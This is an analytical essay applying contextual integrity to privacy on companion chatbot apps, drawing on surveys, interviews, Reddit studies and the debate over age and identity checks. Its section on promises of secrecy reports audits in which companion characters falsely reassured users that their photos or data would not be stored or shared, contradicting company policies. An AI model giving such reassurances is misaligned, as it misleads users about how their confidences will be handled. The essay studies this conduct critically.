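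Some users model characters on real people. Kieserman and colleagues mention characters based on Elon Musk and the singer Jungkook. One creator cast Jungkook as the user's boss, and the character had exchanged more than 25 million messages with users. An invented flirtation with a celebrity conveys no fact about him, so contextual integrity hardly applies. He could more plausibly complain of impersonation than of a privacy violation.

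Modelling a character on a former boyfriend breaks the norms of romance if the creator pastes in his old messages, because he sent them to a partner and they now go to a company. Character.AI makes new characters public by default, so the character's replies could also reveal his messages to strangers. Comparing the character to a diary could justify this only if the character stayed private and nobody else read the messages.

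### Three ways to choose

One way to choose the context is to ask which setting the user believed she was in, since people decide what to reveal on that basis. Dana might never have mentioned her tablets to someone she regarded as a company's representative. Operators also encourage users to see the chatbot as a friend. Trask and colleagues warn that presenting an assistant this way may change what society expects it to disclose. A company that profits from looking like a friend has little basis for objecting when users expect it to keep their confidences.

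But users disagree, and two people could send the same words to the same character, one as a confession and the other as part of a story. This method also gives cynical users too little protection. Someone who assumes that companies read everything would have no complaint when one did, so an operator would owe its users less privacy if it had a bad reputation.

The operator's description is more uniform, and people can read it before they sign up. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate products for uses with different privacy needs, and cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which keep health conversations apart from others. A companion operator could similarly offer a diary that staff cannot open and a storytelling service whose drafts they may sample. But this approach has the same weakness as defining the context by business model, because an operator could label what Dana confided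 as entertainment and so give itself permission to read it. Nissenbaum points out that physicians keep their duty of confidentiality when a patient telephones instead of visiting, and relabelling a conversation shouldn't remove such a duty either. An operator's description should be able to add to its obligations, as when it advertises a confidant, but not reduce them.

Nissenbaum's own approach is to ask what the exchange is for. She wrote in 2015 that the norms for an app should follow its "social meaning, or function", so people can expect the fitness tracker Fitbit to treat their information differently from Uber. If Dana's exchange is for confiding, having staff routinely read her messages works against that purpose, for the same reason that passing them to an advertiser does.

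However, someone has to decide what the exchange is for. Dana's conversation comforts her, entertains her and earns the operator money, so an analyst could choose whichever function gives the desired answer. *Position* warns that defining a context by a specific task, instead of as a broad social setting, often leads researchers to misread its norms. Someone, or some software, would also have to read each message to classify its function, and if an employee did this, the test would require the act in dispute.

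Function still seems the best basis for choosing the context, and the other two methods can provide evidence of it. Users' beliefs about what they are doing help to show what the exchange is for, and surveys such as *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) can test whether others share their expectations. Advertising shows what the operator invited users to do. If the function remains unclear, the operator can follow the strictest norm that plausibly fits, without having to read any conversations.

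Some verdicts are the same whichever method or context the analyst chooses. An employee who reads Dana's chats out of curiosity breaks the norms of all four contexts, since even a shop's staff may not browse customers' records for that reason. An employee who tells Dana's boss what she wrote also breaks the norms of all four. If Dana asks support staff to look at a strange reply, they may read it in all four contexts because she has chosen to show it to them.

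Whether routine grading is acceptable does depend on which context we choose, since only the consumer service clearly allows it. The contexts divide differently when someone is in danger. If Dana wrote that she planned to take all her remaining tablets tonight, a friend should get help and a therapist could break confidence to do so. A priest could not, and a diary would have no reader. Most people would probably want the employee to act like the friend or therapist, so reading a message for this reason is easier to defend than reading it to grade a reply, provided the operator uses what it learns only to help her.

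## The recipient: the character, the company and the people behind it

Dana told a companion character that she had stopped taking her antidepressants, but her words went to a server that the operator runs. Applying contextual integrity means identifying a recipient for every flow of information, and the choice of recipient affects how many flows there are to judge. If the character received the message, an employee who reads it later is a new recipient, and somebody has to justify passing it on. If the operator received it from the start, the employee looks more like a clerk opening a letter addressed to the firm. Or Dana's message may start two flows, one to the character and one to the operator, under different norms.

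### The character as a confidant

The theory identifies recipients by their roles, and the character has the role of a confidant. The five parameters don't require a recipient to be human. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical article from Oxford, defines the receiver as a person or system in a position to receive the information.

Some users treat the character as a recipient. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults who had been romantically involved with an AI partner. One man discussed his real life with one character and kept to invented roles with the others, which he compared to behaving differently in different houses. A woman posted intimate conversations online, then felt so guilty about not asking her AI partner first that she deleted the posts and confessed. Both applied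 rules about what a particular recipient may know or pass on, and a description that left out the character would miss these rules.

But the character may be an unusual kind of recipient. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a person or system acquires someone's information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. A security camera whose footage nobody watches has only weak access. Weak access can still hurt people, for instance when software uses their data to refuse them a mortgage. Strong access matters even without such consequences, because people care how others see them.

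Whether a chatbot has strong access depends on whether this requires conscious experience or only understanding what a message means. If understanding is enough, the article expects AI systems to qualify fairly soon, and a model that can infer Dana's state of mind from a few sentences arguably already does. If conscious experience is required, the article considers strong access less likely soon, though still possible.

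If a chatbot has only weak access, and the operator seals the record so that nobody can read it, Dana could get advice without anyone learning about her antidepressants. Register and colleagues call this "accessless" care, and no human therapist can offer it. Human-like software could therefore give people more privacy than they have now. But that privacy depends on the operator keeping the record sealed, whatever the character is like.

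The article's greater concern is the opposite effect. People develop a rapport with software that talks like a person, and they tell it more when it appears to confide in them. The software can then draw inferences from what they disclose, the company can often read it, and engineers have trouble removing it from a model trained on it. The evidence on disclosure is mixed, since some studies found that human-like machines make people uncomfortable and less forthcoming. The article presents its predictions as tentative.

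They also point out that a chatbot can take over a familiar role without the abilities that justified the role's norms. Patients may confide in a therapist partly because the therapist can empathise with them. If a chatbot can't, the norm that makes it appropriate to confide in a therapist may not extend to the chatbot.

A more basic problem with treating the character as the only recipient is that the character, unlike a friend, can't choose whether to keep Dana's secret. The operator stores the conversation and decides who else may read it.

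### The character as a channel

On another view, the character is only the means by which information reaches the operator, just as a telephone handset carries a call but is not its recipient. When Dana uses her companion, no other person takes part in the conversation. The operator runs the software, sets limits on what characters may do, keeps the messages and earns the money.

Researchers who work with contextual integrity have raised a similar concern about the word "agent". In *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026) write that participants at a June 2026 symposium, which discussed AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, repeatedly raised the social and philosophical assumptions behind the word. These assumptions can obscure who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes. Participants also worried that describing software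 in human terms may hide a company's commercial incentives and lead users to overestimate their control. The word "companion" probably misleads people more than "agent" does, because people expect an agent to work for somebody but don't usually think of a friend that way.

Treating the character as a channel makes it clear that the operator is responsible for the record. However, it misdescribes what Dana did, since she would hardly have written to the company about her antidepressants. It also gives the operator a convenient defence, because the operator can say it is only using what she chose to tell it.

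"The operator" is also too broad a description of a recipient. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examine cases in which AI companies report users to the police without a request. They divide the process into five stages, each with its own recipient:

| Stage | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The AI model, which the company operates | To generate a reply |
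| Detection | An automated detection system | To find risks or breaches of policy |
| Review | The company's staff | To decide whether to report the user |
| Referral | The police | To prevent harm |
| Subsequent use | Prosecutors and courts | To punish a crime |

In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and Anthropic contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. If the company was the recipient from the start, her words didn't reach anyone new until the police received them. But a person who reads a message to decide whether to call the police is doing something different from a model that generates a reply. Cheon and colleagues therefore assess each stage separately and ask the company to justify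 every use of a conversation beyond replying to it. They present this starting point as their own moral choice because they think norms for conversations with AI are not yet established.

An operator may send parts of a conversation to other companies without meaning to. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of data leaks from AI chat platforms, found privacy policies that describe outside analytics tools as collecting page views, clicks and the length of visits. On an ordinary website, these data may reveal little about what a visitor is thinking, but a chat platform builds parts of its pages from what users type. If the platform names each chat after the opening message and puts that name in the page title, a tool that records page titles would collect "Stopping my antidepressants", even if neither Dana nor the operator meant to send it.

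### One message, two flows

Masur (2019) distinguishes horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, from vertical privacy, which concerns institutions such as companies and governments. Someone who hides a holiday photo from her boss on a social network is protecting her horizontal privacy. Whether the network may analyse the photo is a question of vertical privacy. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) applies this distinction to companion chatbots. On a social network, friends and the company are separate. With a companion, the company also creates and runs the conversation partner, so users face both kinds of privacy problem in the same chat.

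Dana's message can therefore be described as two flows:

| Parameter | Flow to the character | Flow to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and sender | Dana | Dana |
| Recipient | A confidant | The provider of the service |
| Information type | Use of psychiatric medication | The same words, plus the time and her account details |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | To produce the reply and run the service |

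Either flow can violate privacy without the other doing so. Kajiwoto, one platform in Ma and colleagues' study, lets several people talk to the same character in a live room. If Dana's character mentioned her antidepressants there, it would break her confidence even though the operator had learned nothing new. Conversely, the operator could send her messages to an advertiser even if the character was discreet in conversation.

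Although the character and the operator are separate, the duty of confidence binds both, so the operator can't claim that its terms of service alone govern what it does with a message. A hospital interpreter is in a similar position. Her role differs from the doctor's, but she hears what a patient says only because the patient is confiding in the doctor, so she may use it only to interpret. The operator likewise gets Dana's message only because Dana is confiding in the character. It may need to keep the message longer than an interpreter would, since a companion has to remember past conversations, but this doesn't entitle it to use the message for other purposes.

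Describing the exchange as two flows is therefore most useful. We can then include the rules that users follow with the character and hold the operator responsible for the record, without having to settle whether the software understands what Dana wrote.

Other people may be involved too. Eight of Ma and colleagues' participants had formed relationships with characters already available on public platforms, many written by other users. These creators can delete, hide or sell a character, and one participant wrote her AI partner a farewell story after learning that its creator had sold it. In a live room, other people can read what a user writes, and another participant was suspicious of anyone who joined and watched without typing. An analyst mapping the information flows in such a room would have to include these silent visitors, and any moderators, as recipients.

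### How users manage both relationships

Chiu and Foote interviewed fifteen users of companion apps over Zoom in February and March 2025. They recruited eight men and seven women, aged 18 to 44, through an online research panel and a Reddit community for Replika users. Ten mainly used Replika. Chiu and Foote asked participants what they told their companions, who they thought could see it and whom it belonged to. They then grouped recurring ideas in the transcripts into themes. They found few new ideas after about ten interviews, but did five more to check.

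Participants relied on habits from human relationships when dealing with the character. Many began with small disclosures and shared more as the companion remembered earlier conversations and came to feel familiar. Several considered it safer than a friend because it had no connection to anyone in their lives and couldn't gossip. One participant still followed the rules of gossip and avoided telling the companion anything about other people that the participant would be upset to say to their faces.

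Participants were more wary of the company. They withheld full names, photos or social security numbers, and four used false names. One reasoned that nobody could trace text to its author, whereas a face would be easy to trace. This view of text was probably too optimistic for someone who chats every day, because the details in a long log can identify its author.

Participants felt most powerless after they sent a message. They could choose what to type, but many doubted they could retrieve or erase it. One assumed the company would keep a copy even if the app had a delete button. Chiu and Foote call this "vertical resignation". Some participants chose not to think about the company at all, because constant caution would have spoiled the intimacy they wanted.

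Participants also disagreed about who owned the conversations. One thought they belonged to the user, Replika and the company together, while another claimed sole ownership. A third was content for the companion to share them with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with".

Ma and colleagues found that users regarded their conversations as jointly owned, and they call the AI partner a new type of co-owner, using the term from Communication Privacy Management. Chiu and Foote call the arrangement "simulated co-ownership" because the character can't negotiate rules with the user or be held to them. These descriptions are compatible, since Ma and colleagues mainly describe how the relationship feels to users, while Chiu and Foote ask whether the character can do what a co-owner is supposed to do. The second question matters more for judging a privacy violation, because Dana needs someone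 who can keep her information confidential.

Fifteen active users, mostly of one app, can't show how common any of these attitudes is, and the sample included no one who had left an app over privacy. The interviews do show that a user can trust the character and distrust the company at the same time. Users who hide their names are taking precautions against the company, which is different from giving it permission. An operator might argue that these users know the company is listening and have accepted this, but someone who lowers her voice in a café because strangers might overhear has not agreed to let them record her.

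### When the character promises to keep a secret

One woman in Ma and colleagues' study wanted to send her AI partner a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. It told her not to worry and wrote, "I won't store it". Reassured, she sent a picture of herself in a new dress by the sea. She also told the interviewers she felt deceived when she discovered an inconspicuous setting for stopping the company from training on her data.

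In the terms of contextual integrity, the reply contained a transmission principle, that the photo would pass to the partner without being stored. But the operator sets the retention rules, and the character's reply doesn't change them. The reply also wasn't a reliable report of those rules. A language model generates text that fits the conversation, and it may have no accurate information about the operator's current data practices unless the operator supplies it. Reassurance fits the role of a loving partner, so the model may offer it whether or not it is true.

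Such answers appear to be common. *Trust Me Over My Privacy Policy*, a 2024 audit of AI girlfriend apps by Ragab, Mannan and Youssef, compared what the chatbots told users about privacy with the companies' written policies. In *Let's Get Back to Flirting*, an undated poster that cites work from as late as October 2025, Mishevska, Cebe and Rehayee repeated the test on 15 AI boyfriend apps. Using throwaway accounts, they asked each app 16 standard questions about topics such as location tracking, training, deletion and sharing with other companies, then checked the first answer to each question against the app's policy.

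On average, 11 of the 16 answers (about 69%) contradicted the policy, and every app had inconsistencies. Some chatbots professed devotion, with lines such as "It's just you and me", even where the policy disclosed data sharing. Others flirted, changed the subject, or presented storing messages as a way to protect the user. The policies were hard to read, which gives users another reason to ask the character.

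The boyfriend apps contradicted their policies more often than the 19 girlfriend apps in the comparison, especially about data collection and security. The character's gender may have little to do with this, since the two teams tested different apps at different times. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently another time, so one answer per question gives only a rough estimate for any single app. A false statement about the policy also doesn't prove that the company used the data. Still, a user who relied on these answers would often have been wrong about the terms on which she was sharing information.

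Since the character can't be held to its promise, either the operator is bound by it or nobody is. It makes more sense to hold the operator responsible, because the operator offers the character to the public, benefits when users confide in it, and is the only party that can keep the promise. If a hotel receptionist tells a guest there are no cameras in the bedrooms, the hotel can't excuse filming her by pointing to a policy on its website.

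An operator could reply that it can't predict every sentence its software will produce, and that users can persuade a character to promise almost anything. That is a good reason to ignore promises that belong only to a story, such as a pirate captain's oath to take a secret to the grave. But the woman with the photo was asking about a real picture, and she acted on the answer. If an operator knows that its characters often give false assurances, their unpredictability is a reason to take more care.

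If the operator keeps her photo for training, the operator departs from the principle on which she sent it, which is a prima facie violation. Holding the photo briefly so the model can respond would be easier to justify, because the exchange she wanted may be impossible otherwise. The promise strengthens her case, but the operator could violate her privacy even without one, since the norms of friendship and romance already protect confidences.

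False assurances could also distort the analysis. At the June symposium, Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes people's expectations or exploits cues about the setting to make a questionable flow appear acceptable. A character that keeps promising secrecy can make a disclosure look like a private exchange between two parties and draw attention away from the company that stores it. Apthorpe proposed combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and use only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The operator would then have to show why it still needs the photo once the character has replied, regardless of what the user believes.

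Chiu and Foote recommend limiting repeated assurances of privacy and exclusivity, and Ma and colleagues suggest having the chatbot explain the platform's data practices when users ask. An operator could do both by giving the model the platform's actual data rules and having it step out of character to answer direct questions about storage. The woman with the photo would then have learned what the company might do with it before deciding whether to send it.

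## The norms: what users regard as appropriate

Companies that store people's conversations with companion chatbots are new, and users have had little time to settle on rules for them. What users expect of these companies is therefore less obvious than what most people expect of a friend, which is not to repeat a confidence. Researchers have looked for these norms by surveying users, interviewing them and reading what they write to each other online.

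### How researchers look for a norm

Vignette surveys can isolate the effect of one parameter. Suppose people rate two scenarios in which a companion app shares Dana's messages about her antidepressants with her consent. The app sends them to her doctor in the first scenario and to an advertiser in the second. If the average rating falls from 70 to 20, the recipient explains the difference, because nothing else has changed. Real surveys usually vary several parameters at random and separate their effects statistically. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) credits the technology ethicist Kirsten Martin with adapting the method to contextual integrity.

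*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,731 American adults about 3,840 information flows from household devices, such as a fitness tracker sending its owner's exercise routine to a doctor. Each person rated the acceptability of 82 flows on a scale from −2 to 2, and the researchers used the average ratings to identify norms. Flows with the owner's consent averaged between 0.58 and 1.38, depending on the recipient. Flows for advertising averaged between −1.51 and −1.24, lower than flows with no stated condition.

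However, an average can hide disagreement. If half the respondents rate a flow 2 and the other half rate it −2, it scores 0, just as it would if nobody minded either way, but only fairly uniform ratings suggest a norm. Respondents may also read the same words differently ("immediate family" could include cousins), and their ratings don't explain their reasons. The wording of the question also matters. Apthorpe and colleagues asked about a device's "owner", while many surveys ask about "my data". People can answer a question about their own data according to their own tastes, whereas a norm is supposed to apply to everyone.

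Interviews can supply the reasons, and they sometimes reveal recipients that the researchers hadn't thought of. But a few dozen interviews can't show how common a view is, and interviewees may leave out whatever embarrasses them. Online discussions have the advantage of being unprompted. People often state a norm only when they think someone has broken it, and other users may then agree or argue. But contented users have less reason to post, and researchers seldom know who the posters are.

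None of these methods can establish that a norm is good. That question is for the evaluation stage, but Kumar and colleagues found that researchers who use the theory to analyse data mostly stop before that stage.

### What ChatGPT users found appropriate

Sarah Tran and colleagues came closest to measuring norms for chatbots directly when they surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and only a minority of respondents used it to discuss the subjects people bring to a companion. About 27% had discussed their mental health with it, 21% their personal relationships and 6% sexual or erotic subjects. The results may not apply to people who talk to a companion character every night.

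In the survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as their browsing history. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about their finances and 13% about legal matters. At least 29% must have both rated chatbot conversations as sensitive and asked about health or wellness, because 82% and 47% add up to 129%.

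*Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) attributes this kind of gap to differences in context, whereas sceptics about privacy often treat it as proof that people don't care as much as they claim. The study varied the recipient and the use of data in vignettes for 569 respondents, and both strongly affected whether a flow of sensitive information met people's expectations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has accepted one flow, in exchange for an answer. She can object without contradicting herself if the conversation then goes to an insurer.

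Tran and colleagues tested flows of the second sort. In each vignette, someone had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations with another party. The vignettes varied seven details:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as advertising, fighting terrorism or training AI models
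- which conversations were shared
- whether the user had been asked in advance, merely told, or not told
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether personally identifying information was removed

These details can combine in 10,080 ways. Each respondent rated 30 vignettes from 0 to 100, both for how appropriate the use was and for how much it would concern them. That gave 9,000 judgments, fewer than the number of possible vignettes, so the study could estimate the average effect of changing one detail but not judge most particular combinations. The statistical model was roughly:

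rating = baseline + effects of the details + the respondent's general leniency + error

In the baseline flow, an American hospital received all of the respondent's conversations to improve users' experience with AI, with advance consent, anonymisation and identifying information removed. This flow scored 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. The table gives the estimated effect of changing one detail at a time.

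| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked | −0.4 (no clear effect) | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (borderline) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (no clear effect) | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
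| Advertising instead of improving users' experience | −0.7 (no clear effect) | +0.1 (no clear effect) |
| Health conversations only, instead of all conversations | −0.4 (no clear effect) | +1.3 (no clear effect) |

Only the transmission principles had clear effects, and Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives the data. But the effects were small. Removing all three safeguards lowered the predicted appropriateness rating from 41.4 to 33.8, while individual ratings typically varied by about 31 points. Even with all three in place, the predicted rating for the baseline flow was below the neutral midpoint of 50.

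Tran and colleagues also emphasize asking for consent in advance, but the estimates don't show that asking users is better than just telling them. Respondents objected to flows they hadn't been told about, but rated being told and being asked almost the same. This suggests that people minded the secrecy, and it is weak support for an operator that wants to rely on a consent box.

### Why the recipient seemed not to matter

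If people really don't distinguish between a hospital and a technology company, that is a problem for contextual integrity, because recipients are central to its norms. The result also conflicts with earlier surveys. Apthorpe and colleagues found large differences between recipients, and Martin and Nissenbaum found that both recipient and use mattered. Tran and colleagues adapted their vignettes from Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton's *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, which found that Facebook users' comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose and whether users knew about the collection.

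The sample was large enough to detect a big average difference. The estimate for a technology company has a margin of error of about two points either way, so a ten-point gap between it and a hospital is very unlikely. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. The answers to their other questions fit this explanation. Respondents were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its replies (63 out of 100), which keeps the information inside the service, but unwilling to have it used to make their social media posts more popular (27).

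Alternatively, averaging may have hidden the recipient's effect. Contextual integrity predicts that a recipient is appropriate for some purposes and not for others. Suppose people rate a hospital 60 for assessing mental health and 20 for advertising, and rate a technology company 40 for each. Both recipients average 40, so changing the recipient appears to do nothing, even though it changes the rating for each purpose by 20 points. The vignettes paired recipients and purposes at random, which produced some odd combinations, such as a charitable foundation fighting terrorism. The researchers didn't report whether the recipient's effect depended on the purpose, and they acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows.

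The list of recipients may also have been too narrow. It contained organisations and university researchers but left out people the respondent knew, who may be the recipients users fear most when conversations are intimate.

### What users object to on Reddit

Azam and colleagues looked for norms in users' complaints. They began with 21 companion apps from earlier research, searched for more, and found 79 active Reddit communities devoted to them. They then collected 2,909 posts from 7 November 2024 to 7 November 2025 that matched keywords such as "privacy", "tracking", "memory" and "delete account". After reading a random sample of 100, they created labels for common concerns, unrelated posts and removed posts. They used ChatGPT to help apply the labels, and a researcher checked the final decisions about relevance. The team summarised the posts under each label and grouped the summaries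 by the stage of app use at which the concern mattered most.

They found four patterns:

- **Disproportionate entry requirements:** Users objected when an app demanded identity documents, selfies or access to other accounts that seemed excessive for talking to a character.
- **Intensified sensitivity in intimate use:** As conversations became more personal, users came to see them as something like a diary and worried more about who might read or reuse them.
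- **Interpretive uncertainty and perceived surveillance:** Users couldn't reconcile privacy badges, policies and the software's behaviour, and many concluded that someone was watching them.
- **Irreversibility, persistence and user burden:** Users who wanted to delete their conversations or leave found it difficult, and had to work out their own ways to protect themselves.

Some of these posts contain a nearly complete norm. One user who refused to link an email account wrote that "a companion doesn't need access to everything in my email account". The recipient is identified by its role, as a companion, and the information type is the contents of the email account. The objection also depends on a view of what a companion is for. A survey rating of 17 out of 100 would not include this reasoning.

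The keywords selected people who were already discussing privacy, so the posts can't show how common these views are. Azam and colleagues also don't report how many posts fit each pattern or how many of the 2,909 posts remained after filtering. A researcher's checks reduce the risk of using ChatGPT to help with labelling, but the description of the method includes no error rate. The sequence of patterns should also be read with some caution, because the team sorted concerns by stage and didn't follow the same users from one stage to the next.

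By contrast, Zhan and colleagues' *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) cites other analyses of similar online communities, in which users often normalised or romanticised intimate disclosure and treated it as a sign of connection. Users may well hold both attitudes, but a search for "privacy" and "delete account" will find more of the objections.

### From curiosity to intimacy to ending

Ma and colleagues asked their 17 participants about the beginning, the intimate period and the end of their relationships with AI partners. They recruited adults in Asia, Europe and North America through online communities between April and July 2025, and interviewed them in English or Chinese for 48 minutes on average. Some people asked their AI partners whether to take part and then declined, so the sample may exclude some of the users who rely most on a partner's advice about privacy.

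Sixteen participants started out of curiosity, and only one set out to date an AI. One woman began by asking ChatGPT for workout advice, and another by researching a legal case. Early disclosures could be modest. One man gave his first name, age and perhaps his country.

All 17 said they became more open as they grew attached. Thirteen came to share personal details such as sexual experiences, traumatic memories, medical conditions or gossip about other people. One woman said she would choose her AI partner over privacy "every single day". In contextual integrity's terms, the character's role had changed from a tool or a stranger to a partner, so it became appropriate to tell it more, even though the operator's role hadn't changed. A survey that mixes new users with people in long relationships could therefore average together quite different norms.

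People often delete things after a break-up with a human partner, because the former partner might expose them. Eleven participants instead wanted to preserve the memory of their AI relationships. Only seven had been through a break-up. The interviewers asked the others to imagine one, and they may feel differently if it happens.

Participants saw the platform, its moderators, the creators of characters and the wider community of users as involved in their relationships. Twelve were active in the community, swapping advice and stories. Five had come across moderators, and some saw them as enemies of the relationship. A woman whose AI partner was banned from a live room complained that the moderator had acted without her consent or her partner's.

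The most common worry, which eleven participants mentioned, was that other people would see their conversations, especially friends, relatives or colleagues. Seven worried about surveillance by the platform, six about gaps in the law, and six about the AI partner obtaining or remembering too much. This helps explain why a list of institutions might miss the effect of the recipient. It also shows why norms from one setting can't simply be applied to another. Apthorpe and colleagues found that immediate family was among the most acceptable recipients of smart-home data. But for a married woman who hides her AI partner's ring from her husband, he may be the worst recipient of the chats.

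### Shared norms, preferences and resignation

Among Ma and colleagues' participants, eight were generally open about personal information and nine were more cautious. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, one user drew the line at secrets of "medium range". But people with different preferences can still share a norm, as when people who disagree about what to tell a friend agree that the friend shouldn't repeat it.

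The surveys contain some evidence of this kind of agreement. Martin and Nissenbaum grouped respondents by their general attitude to privacy and found that the groups largely agreed on what counted as a violation. Even those classed as "unconcerned" thought the vignettes, on average, failed to meet their expectations. Tran and colleagues found no sign that people with stronger privacy concerns cared more about not being told, though these people gave lower ratings overall. A respondent whose worry about ChatGPT was 28 points above average (a typical amount of variation) rated flows about five points less appropriate, which is slightly more than the effect of not being told. People seem to agree on the direction of the norm but differ in how strongly they object.

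The norm users seem most likely to share is that a companion may use what they tell it but shouldn't look for more. Some of Ma and colleagues' participants were happy for an AI partner to recall what they had told it, but thought it would be invasive for it to research them or infer new facts about them. The Reddit user who refused to link an email account made a similar distinction. Tran and colleagues' respondents were willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for personalised replies, but not to their search history (35 out of 100), devices (21) or email (17). Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month made little difference to these answers. The three studies used different methods and mostly different kinds of user, so one survey's wording probably doesn't explain the agreement.

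Users agree less about later uses of their conversations. Some Reddit users objected specifically to having their roleplay used for training, whereas Tran and colleagues' respondents rated training about the same as advertising or research into AI's risks. Users also disagree about keeping old conversations. Many of Ma and colleagues' participants treasured their records, while some Reddit users were trying to erase theirs. One possible norm, that users decide how long their records last, would reconcile these views, but none of the studies tested it directly.

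Resignation is harder to separate from approval. Five of Ma and colleagues' participants had little practical worry about privacy, and the reasons for low concern varied across the group. One man trusted the company because he had talked to its chief executive and believed that the data was encrypted. Another thought his information was already public, and a third participant thought of her data as one drop in the sea. The first man was relying on the company to protect his conversations, so his lack of concern doesn't suggest that he would accept their wider use. The second had only concluded that objecting was pointless, and the third that nobody would single her out.

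Tran and colleagues asked separately what people expected and what they thought appropriate. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private (40 out of 100) and rated the sharing of those chats as inappropriate (38). Expecting a practice evidently didn't make it acceptable to them. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a similar result from Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi's vignette survey of 598 people about AI-generated inferences and predictions, in which more resigned respondents rated those flows as less appropriate. Continued use therefore isn't good evidence that users' norms favour the operator.

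## Verification: why proof of age or identity can violate the norms

Users who distrust an operator often keep using its app, but a verification demand can make them leave. Such a demand requires users to prove their age or identity before using a service. One Reddit user in Azam and colleagues' material, who admitted to being "very addicted" to a companion service, planned to quit if it asked for ID. Another objected to the demand, asking whether people would really have to give personal information "just to talk to imaginary characters".

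Contextual integrity can turn this reaction into an argument with four premises:

1. People can normally confide in a friend, keep a diary or join in a story without proving who they are.
2. A verification demand adds an information flow that these activities don't normally involve.
3. A flow that departs from an established norm is a prima facie violation.
4. Neither the purposes of companionship nor any wider interest or value justifies the extra flow.

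If all four premises are true, the demand violates users' privacy. The third is part of the theory itself, so critics have to dispute one of the others. They have most to say about the fourth, because age checks are meant to protect children.

### What people show before they confide

People can often confide without proving their age or identity. Friends don't ask to see a passport, Catholics can confess from behind a screen without giving a name, and shops sell diaries to anyone. Therapy is a weaker example because clinics usually record a patient's name and date of birth, although many crisis lines ask for neither.

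Dana's friends don't need to see her papers because they already know her name, her face and roughly how old she is. But they learned these things gradually, revealed as much in return, and don't keep a copy of her driving licence. These differences weaken an operator's argument that it is only asking for what any friend would have. A companion character also works just as well without these details. Four of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed used false names with their companions.

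Age is harder to dismiss than identity because the norms of friendship and romance depend on it. An adult may flirt with another adult but not with a fourteen-year-old. People who talk face to face can usually tell when someone is a child, and we expect them to act accordingly. A chatbot that receives only text can't see the user. The first premise is therefore sound as a claim that people needn't prove who they are, but weaker as a claim that they never need to establish that they are adults, particularly before a romantic or sexual scene.

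Someone might also argue that companion apps are too new to have any norms about entry. A demand for proof of age or identity would then fall into what Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call a gap, and it would still need evaluating. There would no longer be a presumption against the demand, but the operator would have to defend it on the same grounds.

### What the demand adds

Suppose Dana has talked to her companion chatbot for six months under an invented name, using an email address she created for the purpose. The operator now asks for a photo of her driving licence and a selfie to compare with it.

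The check introduces a new type of information. A licence shows a user's full name, face, exact date of birth and licence number, and often their home address, but the operator only needs to know whether they are over 18. The recipient is often new too, because many operators hire a vendor to run the check. One of the Reddit users reassured others that their platform never saw the photo or ID, and that the vendor deleted both within a week. If so, the operator learns less, but Dana's licence still goes to a company she has never dealt with.

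The transmission principle changes too. Dana chose to tell the character about her antidepressants, in confidence, whereas she would send the licence to avoid losing access. An operator can fairly tell a new user that this is an ordinary condition of a contract, because nobody has to use a companion app. But Dana would lose six months of conversations and a character that remembers them, and users have more to lose the later an operator asks.

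Nissenbaum's norms of appropriateness cover requests for information too, so a request can be improper even if Dana refuses it and no information moves. But her main loss is then that the operator has shut her out, and a complaint about that concerns fairness more than exposure.

The Reddit users objected to different parts of the change. One begged others not to send companies their passports or driving licences, because the data could be breached and an ID is hard to replace. Another mocked an operator's wording: "'Non-invasive' tools, and then it says 'facial scan'." The user who refused to link an email account had considered opening a separate one, but said they would use a different product if they wanted a digital assistant.

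Not everyone objected. One user had already handed over an ID "well over a dozen times" and thought one more would change nothing, partly because a photo of an ID wasn't enough to impersonate anyone in their country. This judgment about risk may well be right for that user, but it doesn't address whether a companion service should ask for ID. The same photo could also be more dangerous elsewhere.

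### A name on the log

The check can alter every later use of Dana's conversations. Until now, anyone trying to identify her from her messages would have had to piece together details about her life and match them with an outside source. If the operator keeps her name, or a reference number that leads to it, that work is unnecessary. Her name is then also linked to the six months of messages she has already sent, believing that her pseudonym protected her.

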